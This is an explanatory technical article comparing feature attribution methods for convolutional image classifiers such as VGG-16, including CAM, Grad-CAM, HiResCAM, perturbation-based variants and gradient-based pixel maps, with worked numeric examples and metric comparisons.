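# Feature attribution in convolutional networks: activation-based, gradient-based and perturbation methods compared

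## What an attribution is, and which parts of a convolutional network it scores

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, or each component inside the model, a score for how much it contributed to that output. When the input is a photograph and the parts are pixels, people usually draw the scores as a coloured overlay called a heatmap or saliency map.

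Many of these methods were developed on convolutional networks, which are neural networks built for images. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) say in a Stanford lecture, *Image Classification with CNNs*, that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and that transformers, an architecture first built for language, took over in 2021. Medical imaging researchers still use convolutional networks heavily, along with attributions. *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (2026) applies Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, to four convolutional networks and one transformer, partly so that doctors can check which regions counted most. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists Grad-CAM as one of the two most widely used explanation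 methods in the field.

### One image through VGG-16

VGG-16 is a convenient network to follow because it repeats the same few operations. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it. The network takes a colour image 224 pixels square, or 150,528 numbers at three per pixel, and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes. The 16 in its name is the number of layers with learned weights, of which the first 13 are convolutional and the last three are fully connected.

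A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. The sum is the pre-activation. Here is one position, with a filter that compares the left side of a patch with the right:

```
patch          filter
5  3  1        1  0  -1
6  3  1        1  0  -1
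5  2  0        1  0  -1
```

The left column adds up to 16 and the right column to 2, so the products sum to 14. With a bias of 1, the pre-activation is 15. Flipping the patch, so that the dark side is on the left, changes the sum to −14 and the pre-activation to −13.

The network then applies an activation function. VGG-16 uses ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The 15 stays 15 and the −13 becomes 0. These results are the activations, and they are all that later layers receive. Pre-activations of −13 and −0.1 both become zero, so ranking units by their values before ReLU can give quite a different order from ranking them after it. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a textbook chapter, describes a smaller example in which a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, runs over a white image with a black band. The filter gives 1 where white turns to black,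 −1 where black turns to white and 0 everywhere else. ReLU would keep the white-to-black edge and set the other to zero.

Sliding one filter over the whole picture produces a grid of numbers called a channel, or "feature map" in many papers. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 channels, each 224 by 224, because a border of zeros around the picture keeps the grid from shrinking. Each filter covers every channel of its input, so a first-layer filter has 27 weights (3 × 3 × 3 colours) and a second-layer filter has 576 (3 × 3 × 64 channels).

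Max-pooling follows every two or three convolutional layers. It keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the grid's height and width. Later layers have more channels, but smaller ones, and the last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each 14 by 14. All 13 layers together have 4,224 channels. A heatmap drawn from the last convolutional layer is coarse because each cell lines up with a 16-by-16 block of the picture. But the cell's value depends on a window up to 196 pixels wide, because each convolution and pooling step widens that window.

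The final three layers are fully connected, meaning each output takes a weighted sum of all the inputs. They turn the last channels into 1,000 class scores, also called logits. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle score drops to 0, the leading class's probability rises to 0.79 although its own score is unchanged. Attributing the class score avoids this dependence on the other classes' scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, adopts the score before softmax as its convention.

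### The gradient, and how one backward pass computes it

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes by a tiny amount. Take the first patch above and suppose that the class score is half the activation. Raising the top-left pixel by 0.1 raises the pre-activation by 0.1. ReLU leaves this increase unchanged because the pre-activation, 15, is well above zero, so the score rises by 0.05. The derivative is therefore 0.5 for the top-left pixel. It is −0.5 for the top-right pixel and 0 for each pixel in the middle column.

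Backpropagation computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and every activation in a single backward pass, so the pixels don't have to be changed one at a time. It first runs the network forward once and stores the intermediate values. Then it works back from the class score to the image. At each operation, it multiplies the derivative passed back from later operations by the operation's local derivative. Where one value feeds several later operations, it adds their contributions.

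One backward sweep replaces the n sweeps that the forward version of the calculation would need for n inputs (*Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, 2014), and for VGG-16 n is 150,528. Computing the gradient of one output takes less than six times as much computation as the output itself, and typically two to three times (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015). The backward sweep needs more memory, however, because the values from the forward sweep have to stay in storage for it (Ye, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, while attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives for pixels or channels.

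### What counts as a contribution

A derivative describes a tiny change, whereas "how much did this pixel contribute?" sounds like a question about the pixel being there at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, build the comparison into their definition. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to F(x). The baseline is the reference input that stands for absence. Their argument for having one is that people who blame a cause are implicitly comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. For object recognition they suggest a black image. (That is a choice, and it has consequences. In a photograph of a black cat, the cat already matches the baseline, so swapping its pixels for black changes nothing.)

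The most direct use of a baseline is ablation, in which one replaces a feature with its baseline value and records the change in the output. *Algorithm Descriptions*, in the documentation of the open-source attribution library Captum, defines ablation for single inputs, groups of inputs such as an image region, and values inside a layer. Ablating a channel usually means setting its whole grid to zero.

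A toy function from Sarpong and Commey shows that importance values depend on both the attribution method and the baseline. The function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Setting either input to zero drops the output from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each an importance of 1. These values add up to 2, but the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline (0, 0). Ablation therefore lacks completeness here, the property that importance values add up to F(x) − F(x′). Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, has this property and gives each input one half. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), integrated gradients instead gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Sarpong and Commey accept both answers as valid relative to their baselines, and there seems to be no clear reason to reject either.

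Completeness only constrains the sum of the scores, so it is a weak property on its own. An attribution that assigns the entire difference to the top-left pixel of every picture satisfies it. Users want faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes rather than what looks right to a person. A heatmap that fits closely around a dog looks right, but it is unfaithful if the class score depended mostly on the lawn. This distinction gets lost in practice. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) credits the formal axioms behind integrated gradients with ensuring that its attributions are faithful, but such axioms only exclude particular failures.

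### Pixels, channels, datasets

People use the word "importance" for answers to three different questions.

Which pixels mattered for this image? For VGG-16 the answer is a heatmap with 50,176 positions, and a person can look at it.

An attribution can score the pixels of the input image or the channels inside the network. Captum calls these "primary" and "layer" attribution. A heatmap centred on a dog's face does not show which channels carried the information from the face to the output score. Scoring the channels for that image gives a list of up to 4,224 numbers, with nothing to look at unless someone separately works out what each channel corresponds to.

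Ranking channels by their importance over a dataset requires a rule for combining images, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose a channel raises the class score by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average contribution is 0, but the average size of its contribution is 2, so it ranks last by the first measure and possibly near the top by the second. A third measure is how far accuracy over the whole dataset falls when the channel is removed. A channel with high values only on dogs' snouts might determine which of two terrier breeds the network predicts, yet have little effect on an average over 1,000 classes. Sarpong and Commey treat SAGE, which divides a model's overall predictive performance among its features, as a global measure separate from local attribution.

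### Three families of methods

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele sort the methods into three families by mechanism. The compute requirements below are for one image and largely follow Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*.

| Family | What it reads | Passes through the network | Needs access to the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based | The channels of a layer, usually the last convolutional one, with a weight for each | One forward; often one backward as well, or one extra forward per channel, to set the weights | Yes |
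| Gradient-based | Derivatives of the class score with respect to pixels or channels | One forward and one backward for a plain gradient; one of each per step for integrated gradients | Yes |
| Perturbation | The change in the output after a change to the input or to a channel | One forward per altered copy; no backward | No for pixels, yes for channels |

The methods differ considerably in how much computation they need. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time, takes 729 forward passes on a VGG-16 input with a 16-pixel-square patch that moves 8 pixels per step. Ablating every channel of VGG-16 separately takes 4,224. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. Perturbing pixels takes many passes, but it works even on a model that a company offers only as a service, where outsiders can submit pictures and read scores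 but cannot compute derivatives.

The families overlap. Grad-CAM reads activations and weights them with gradients, so Rao and colleagues class it as activation-based, while Captum classes it as gradient-based. Other methods weight the activations by ablating channels, which is a perturbation technique. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* recognises only two families, gradient and perturbation. A method's family also doesn't show how much of the network the method covers. As Rao and colleagues point out, Grad-CAM in its usual form explains only the part above the last convolutional layer, which is easier than tracing a score back to the pixels.

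### Nobody has the answer key

In a linear model the score is a sum of terms, weight times input, and each term is that input's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The score in VGG-16 doesn't break down this way, because the pixels produce it jointly, through 13 rounds of filtering and ReLU and then the fully connected layers. Anyone with the model can read all 138 million parameters and every activation for a given picture, but none of these values is one pixel's share of the score. Rao and colleagues write that "no ground truth attributions exist".

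In an example from *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. A plain gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed on this picture, or the book may have affected the score, in which case the odd-looking heatmap is the better one. A user can't tell which from the pictures alone, and a second method is of limited help because methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

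So every test of an attribution is indirect. Researchers delete the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and measure how the score changes, randomize the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, or construct a case in which they set the correct answer themselves. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or artifacts of the test. Deleting pixels, for example, can create an artifact because it produces images unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

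## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM: weighting a layer's activations

Most of a convolutional network is far from linear, but in some networks the last step is a weighted sum. Each term in that sum is a contribution to a class score, and class activation mapping (CAM) uses these contributions. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks in which only an averaging step and one layer of weights separate the last convolutional channels from the class scores.

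The averaging step, global average pooling, replaces each channel with the mean of its grid. The class score S is then a weighted sum of these means. Write A_k(i,j) for the activation of channel k at position (i,j), w_k for the channel's weight for the chosen class, and Z for the number of positions:

```
S = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)
  = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k · A_k(i,j) ]
```

The second line changes only the order of addition, so the bracket now holds one number per position. The grid of these numbers is the class activation map. Suppose there are two channels and two positions. The first channel has activations (6, 0) and weight 1, and the second has (2, 2) and weight −0.5. The channel means are 3 and 2, so the score is 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. The map is (5, −1), and its mean is also 2.

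So the map accounts for the whole score, relative to a baseline in which every last-layer activation is zero. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and found that this made little difference to accuracy. Each class has its own weights, so the map also depends on the class. On one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

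VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so CAM can't be applied to it directly. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, a pooling step and a single linear layer, then trained the modified network further on 1.3 million images. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. CAM also gives an exact account of the modified network's decisions, not those of the original VGG-16.

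### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need for retraining by taking the weights from gradients.

1. Run the image through the network and store the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer, each 14 by 14.
2. Run backpropagation from the class score, before softmax, down to those channels. This gives a derivative for every activation, so 512 more grids of 14 by 14.
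3. Average each grid of derivatives. The 512 averages are the channel weights.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the results position by position.
5. Apply ReLU to the sum, then enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

With G_k(i,j) for the derivative of the score with respect to A_k(i,j), the map is

```
α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij G_k(i,j)
L(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i,j) )
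```

In a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU is the CAM map divided by Z, the number of positions. The class score there is the sum over channels of w_k times the mean of channel k, so its derivative with respect to every activation in channel k is w_k/Z. The average of those derivatives, α_k, is therefore also w_k/Z. In the example above, Z is 2, the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and the map before the ReLU is (2.5, −0.5), half of the CAM map. The rescaling in step 5 removes the factor of 1/Z. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM at their last convolutional layer is CAM with a final ReLU.

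On VGG-16 the derivatives vary from position to position, so the weights are only an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues describe them as a partial linearization of the layers above. They tested how well the maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and counting an error when the label or the box was wrong. Grad-CAM did about as well as CAM. For the top prediction, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG-16 and 57.2% for CAM on the modified one. With five predictions allowed, CAM was slightly ahead, at 45.1% against 46.4%.

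"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" compares Grad-CAM and CAM maps with the results of occlusion. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. The paper takes this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model. But 0.254 is a weak correlation, and both maps leave most of the variation in the occlusion results unexplained.

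### The evidence that the final ReLU deletes

A negative value in the weighted sum marks a position that counts against the class. ReLU sets such values to zero, so the map (5, −1) from the two-position example becomes (5, 0). Its mean is now 2.5, which no longer matches the score of 2. The reader also cannot tell regions that counted against the class from regions that contributed nothing.

Selvaraju and colleagues gave a practical reason for the ReLU: they were interested in features with a positive influence, and negative positions probably belonged to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the localization error rose from 59.7% to 75.0% (in a version of the test with one crop per image). But taking the absolute value of every derivative, which counts evidence against the class as evidence for it, lowered the error to 58.2%. As they point out, most ImageNet pictures contain a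 single class, so this test barely penalizes a map for mixing classes up. The result supports using the ReLU to draw boxes, but it is weak evidence that explanations for users should leave out the negative part.

Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging recovers the negative part as a map of the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. Selvaraju and colleagues call this map a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the map is (0, 1), up to the same constant.

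### What averaging the gradients does

Step 3 of Grad-CAM assigns one weight to a whole channel. This causes no error when the derivative is the same at every position in the channel, but when the derivative varies, it can give a position's contribution the wrong sign.

Grad-CAM can highlight a position that lowers the class score, because it averages each channel's gradients over all positions. For example, if a single channel has activations (4, 1) at two positions and gradients (−1, 3), the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns (4, 1) and highlights the first position. But if the score is a linear function of these two activations, the first position lowers it by 4 and the second raises it by 3. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (−4, 3), or (0, 3) after ReLU, which highlights the second position instead.

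This second calculation is HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement for Grad-CAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). They proved that it is exact for any network that ends in one fully connected layer, with or without pooling. In such a network, the score is the sum of weight times activation over all channels and positions, plus a bias, and the gradients are the weights. Each product of gradient and activation is therefore a term in the score, and HiResCAM adds up these terms at each position.

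The proof has two practical limits. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee on VGG-16, because that network has three fully connected layers with ReLU between them. Also, "position" means a cell in the last layer's grid, and each cell depends on a much larger area of the image than the patch the overlay colours in.

To measure how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, and computed Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps on 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs. The distance between Grad-CAM and the true terms was above zero for all 20 classes, from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because the true terms are the HiResCAM map. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from the exact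 answer, but only the proof shows that the answer is exact. In chest scans, the departure could change the interpretation. HiResCAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities in the lungs, while Grad-CAM, on the same network and scan, highlighted the heart and the body wall.

Averaging the gradients loses some accuracy about each position but relies less on any one gradient. This can be useful because, as Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas the activations reliably keep the layout of the image.

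### Where ReLU belongs in the formula

Later methods moved the ReLU or added a second one. LayerCAM applies it to the gradients before multiplying them by the activations. Element-wise Grad-CAM applies it to each product of gradient and activation before summing over channels. Adding a second channel to the example, with activations (2, 2) and gradients (1, −1), shows the difference. Its products are (2, −2), and adding them to the first channel's (−4, 3) gives (−2, 1).

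| Method | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | ReLU( Σ mean(G) · A ) | (4, 1) |
| HiResCAM | ReLU( Σ G · A ) | (0, 1) |
| LayerCAM | ReLU( Σ ReLU(G) · A ) | (2, 3) |
| Element-wise Grad-CAM | ReLU( Σ ReLU(G · A) ) | (2, 3) |

LayerCAM and element-wise Grad-CAM apply a ReLU before summing the channels, which removes the −4 and leaves the second channel's 2. The first position then looks helpful although its total is −2. These maps can highlight a position if any channel there contributes positively to the class score, however negative the other contributions are. The two methods agree here because activations after ReLU are never negative. They can differ in a layer with negative activations, where a negative gradient times a negative activation gives a positive product that element-wise Grad-CAM keeps and LayerCAM drops.

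Cai uses Shapley values to argue that the ReLU belongs outside the sum. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the players can join the game. Cai treats the grid positions as the players and the output as the payoff. If a first-order (linear) approximation describes the output, adding position j changes the payoff by the same amount whichever positions are already included. That amount, Σ_k G_k(j) · A_k(j), is therefore the position's Shapley value, and it equals HiResCAM before ReLU. Its sign shows whether the position increased or decreased the output. Applying ReLU to each channel's term before summing produces a number that is no longer a Shapley value.

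This seems right, but it assumes that the linear approximation is good, which is doubtful for a network like VGG-16. It also supports HiResCAM more directly than Grad-CAM, whose averaged weights give Shapley values only where the gradients are constant across each channel. It does show where to put a ReLU, if one is used. Cai remarks elsewhere in the paper that the original explanation should arguably be the map before ReLU.

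A simple demonstration supports his claim. He took a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog and asked each method to explain "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, the class to which ResNet-18 gave the lowest probability. Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing, while LayerCAM, element-wise Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the animals. Grad-CAM++ is an earlier variant designed for pictures with several objects of one class. It replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted average of only the positive ones. The weights come from higher-order derivatives, which *FD-CAM* (2022) warns may be unstable to compute.

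*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) still clips early, setting negative channel contributions to zero before adding up the channels. It cites Grad-CAM as the precedent, although Grad-CAM lets negative channels offset positive ones and clips afterwards. *NObSP* leaves maps of the negative evidence to future work. It calculates each channel's contribution from a calibration set of 1,000 to 5,000 images, after which a new heatmap needs no backward pass.

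### Weights from perturbation

Because gradients can be noisy, other researchers dropped them and weighted each channel by its measured effect on the class score. Ablation-CAM removes one channel at a time and uses the drop in the class score as that channel's weight. *Score-CAM* (2019) masks the image instead. It enlarges a channel to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel was active stay bright. The channel's weight is the score for this masked image minus the score for a baseline. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) describes a version in which the baseline is a black image. Both methods then form the weighted sum of channels as before.

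Ablation-CAM weights a channel by how much the class score drops when only that channel is removed, while Score-CAM weights it by how much of the score the channel's region can produce almost alone. A channel that duplicates another may therefore have an ablation weight near zero and a high Score-CAM weight. Some versions of Score-CAM, including the one Cai describes, also pass the scores through softmax across the channels, which makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class.

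Neither method fixes the problem caused by giving each channel a single weight. The channel in the earlier example has activations (4, 1) and gradients (−1, 3). If the score is linear, the channel contributes −1 in total, so ablating it raises the score by 1 and its weight is −1. The map is then (−4, −1), which ReLU sets to zero everywhere. Ablation measures the channel's overall effect correctly, but the map still omits the position that raised the score by 3.

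Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need one forward pass per channel, which means 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM's passes can start from the ablated layer, so they take less compute. In Cai's timings with ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes and Score-CAM took more than 32 hours.

According to *Cluster-CAM* (2023), the gradient-free methods perform better and their weights have a clearer meaning. Much of the later work tries to keep those advantages with less computation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, covers several attempts. Ablation-CAM++ removes channels in groups and divides the groups further. ReciproCAM perturbs positions in the layer instead of whole channels, and its developers report a much shorter running time than Score-CAM's. Eigen-CAM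 avoids the repeated forward passes by taking the principal components of the activations, but it uses no class score, so it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Twelve networks and six metrics

Cai's comparison of these methods is the largest in the literature covered here. He ran the gradient-based methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using eight convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and four ResNets, and four sizes of Swin, a transformer. He left out Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM because of their running times, so the comparison can't show whether perturbation weights are worth the extra computation.

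He included his own method, ShapleyCAM, which extends the Shapley argument to a second-order approximation. It corrects each gradient for how the gradients change with the activations, then averages and sums as Grad-CAM does. The correction takes one more backward pass, and the full run took 40 minutes.

Cai also changed the output that the methods explain. With the plain class score, Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" sometimes highlighted the boxer dog beside the cat. Using the softmax probability helps because the map becomes a weighted sum of differences between the target class's map and every other class's map, so regions that support both classes cancel out. But these weighted differences shrink to nothing when the network is almost certain. The map failed on a picture that ResNet-18 labelled "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Cai therefore explains the sum of the class score and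 the logarithm of the probability.

Four of the six metrics use a masked picture, which is the original multiplied by the heatmap. Average drop is the mean percentage fall in the predicted class's probability when the masked picture replaces the original. Increase in confidence is the percentage of pictures for which that probability rises. Coherency compares the heatmap with a new one made from the masked picture. Drop in deletion measures the same fall as average drop but reverses the mask, darkening the highlighted regions, so a large fall is good. Complexity is the overall size of the heatmap. ADCC combines average drop, coherency and complexity into one score out of 100.

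These results are for VGG-16, at the layer before its pooling step. The random baseline gives each channel a random weight between −1 and 1. XGrad-CAM also averages the gradients, but weights each position by its activation.

| Method | Average drop (low is good) | Coherency (high) | Complexity (low) | ADCC (high) | Increase in confidence (high) | Drop in deletion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
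| Random weights | 72.4 | 60.9 | 16.8 | 46.4 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 89.6 | 30.1 | 78.1 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| HiResCAM | 25.1 | 90.4 | 27.9 | 78.4 | 27.7 | 35.7 |
| LayerCAM, element-wise Grad-CAM | 22.5 | 96.2 | 30.5 | 79.6 | 27.2 | 37.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 22.4 | 96.2 | 31.9 | 79.0 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 20.4 | 90.8 | 31.0 | 78.8 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| ShapleyCAM | 22.7 | 89.7 | 29.9 | 78.3 | 30.1 | 38.8 |

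On ADCC, every method scored far higher than random weights, and the methods barely differed from one another. At this layer, Grad-CAM beat random weights by 26 to 32 points. ShapleyCAM, which adds a second-order correction, scored higher than Grad-CAM on all 12 networks, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points. On the eleven networks that end in plain average pooling, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are the same method at this layer, as expected from the algebra.

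The choice of output mattered more than the choice of method. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, switching from the plain class score to Cai's sum lowered the average drop from 30.2 to 18.7. The other methods he tested on that network, apart from random weights, had average drops between 18.7 and 19.9.

These metrics can show that a heatmap is much better than chance, but they don't seem able to rank the better ones. The methods that clip early, which highlighted a cat and a dog to explain an orchid, have the best ADCC in the VGG-16 table. Cai also points to "Fake-CAM", a trivial method that gives equal weight to nearly every pixel. It gets almost perfect average drop, coherency and increase in confidence because the masked picture is nearly the same as the original.

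### Resolution and the choice of layer

A Grad-CAM map on VGG-16 contains 196 values. It looks smooth because it is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, which adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as a starting point for outlining objects and found that thin objects such as bicycles were lost, probably because of the low resolution. Resolution matters for bigger objects too. Zhou and colleagues removed GoogLeNet's final convolutional layers, which increased its last grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The top-five localization error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the network classified images slightly less accurately.

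Grad-CAM works badly on earlier layers, even though their grids are finer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse at shallower layers, whose units respond to local features, such as edges, that many classes share. They tried to recover the detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes on the cat, but it later failed a test with randomized weights.

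Even a small change in the choice of layer can affect the scores. When Cai moved from the layer before pooling to the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM's ADCC on ResNet-50 hardly changed (78.6 and 78.5), but on VGG-16, HiResCAM fell from 78.4 to 48.6 and LayerCAM from 79.6 to 64.1. On the smallest Swin, using an earlier normalization step inside the last block lowered Grad-CAM's score from 75.1 to 29.0, well below the 46.5 that random weights scored there. A published heatmap is therefore difficult to interpret or reproduce if its layer isn't stated.

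### Locating an object and explaining a decision

Zhou and colleagues proposed CAM as a way to find objects without training on bounding boxes. Their best network had a top-five localization error of 37.1% on the test set, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. Later papers kept the localization tests and treated success in them as a sign of a good explanation.

Draelos and Carin object that this assumes what the explanation is supposed to find out. If a network recognizes trains by the tracks, a correct heatmap overlaps little with the train and scores low, while one that wrongly highlights the train scores higher. Their own results fit this objection. On the ResNet-34 variant, where HiResCAM is provably exact, Grad-CAM overlapped more with the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). They also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid raters, with five raters per pair. For most classes, the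 raters more often judged the highlight from Grad-CAM, the less accurate method, to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, raters chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%.

Selvaraju and colleagues' test with an adversarial image, a picture altered very slightly to fool a network, is another case where Grad-CAM locates objects well but explains the network's decision poorly. VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner" for a photograph of a dog and a cat, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues counted this as robustness, which is right if the purpose is to locate the animals. The map is little use for explaining why the network rejected "boxer", because it shows what still supported that class and leaves out both the evidence against it and the much larger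 score for "airliner".

A Grad-CAM heatmap that misses the expected object can show what the network relies on instead. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network reached 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%, and in their examples the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead.

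Researchers still disagree about how to judge an explanation without relying on overlap. Draelos and Carin hold that only a proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of network, a requirement that no method in this family meets for VGG-16. Cai agrees that localization is the wrong test, but considers agreement with human logic more reliable than the existing metrics. By that standard, a map of the white coat would have been judged better than a map of the face, even for the first network, which had learned to use the face.

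## Integrated gradients, and how a gradient passes through ReLU

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. Scoring individual pixels requires carrying a signal back through all 13 convolutional layers and their ReLUs. Some pixel-level methods change how the signal passes through a ReLU, while others keep the ordinary gradient but compute it at more than one input image.

### The plain gradient

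A convolutional network's class score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but close to any one picture I₀ a linear function approximates it:

```
S(I) ≈ w · I + b,   where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀
```

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed drawing w, the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, as a heatmap. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the heatmap shows the largest absolute value. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot.

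That is sensitivity, which can differ greatly from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose value in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro does far more in the second investment. But suppose the investor has put 1,000 euros into the first and 10 into the second. The first then contributes 1,050 euros to the total and the second only 100. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution and the contributions a global one. (Both describe a single input, so "global" here has nothing to do with averaging over a dataset.)

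### Why the maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps usually show a rough cloud of bright specks around the object and others scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that these specks appear because the derivatives themselves fluctuate. They gradually changed a picture by an amount too small to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every intermediate picture correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal. One would expect this because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

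Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the picture:

```
M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂x at (x + noise),   noise ~ N(0, σ²)
```

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a σ of 10% to 20% of the picture's range of values worked well for their Inception network, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The average of the gradients estimates the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoothed version of the network, which may not be what the user wanted to know about. Comparing maps by eye for 200 random pictures, they found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient. They acknowledged that the improvement might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

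They also raised the possibility that the specks are accurate, and that scattered pixels do affect the network's output. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Kim and colleagues replaced the top-left corner of every training picture with random values, then trained a network on the pictures. The corner carried no information about the class, yet the gradient maps were nonzero there, so they concluded that such maps can be inaccurate.

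That conclusion seems too strong. A nonzero derivative in the corner means that the score responds to those pixels, and training doesn't force that response to be exactly zero. The map accurately shows the network's sensitivity, but it is a poor guide to which pixels carry information about the class.

Plotting choices also affect how a map looks. A few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and the map can come out almost entirely black unless these values are capped, which Smilkov and colleagues do at the 99th percentile. Taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, probably because the sign of the gradient depends on the lighting. For example, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones.

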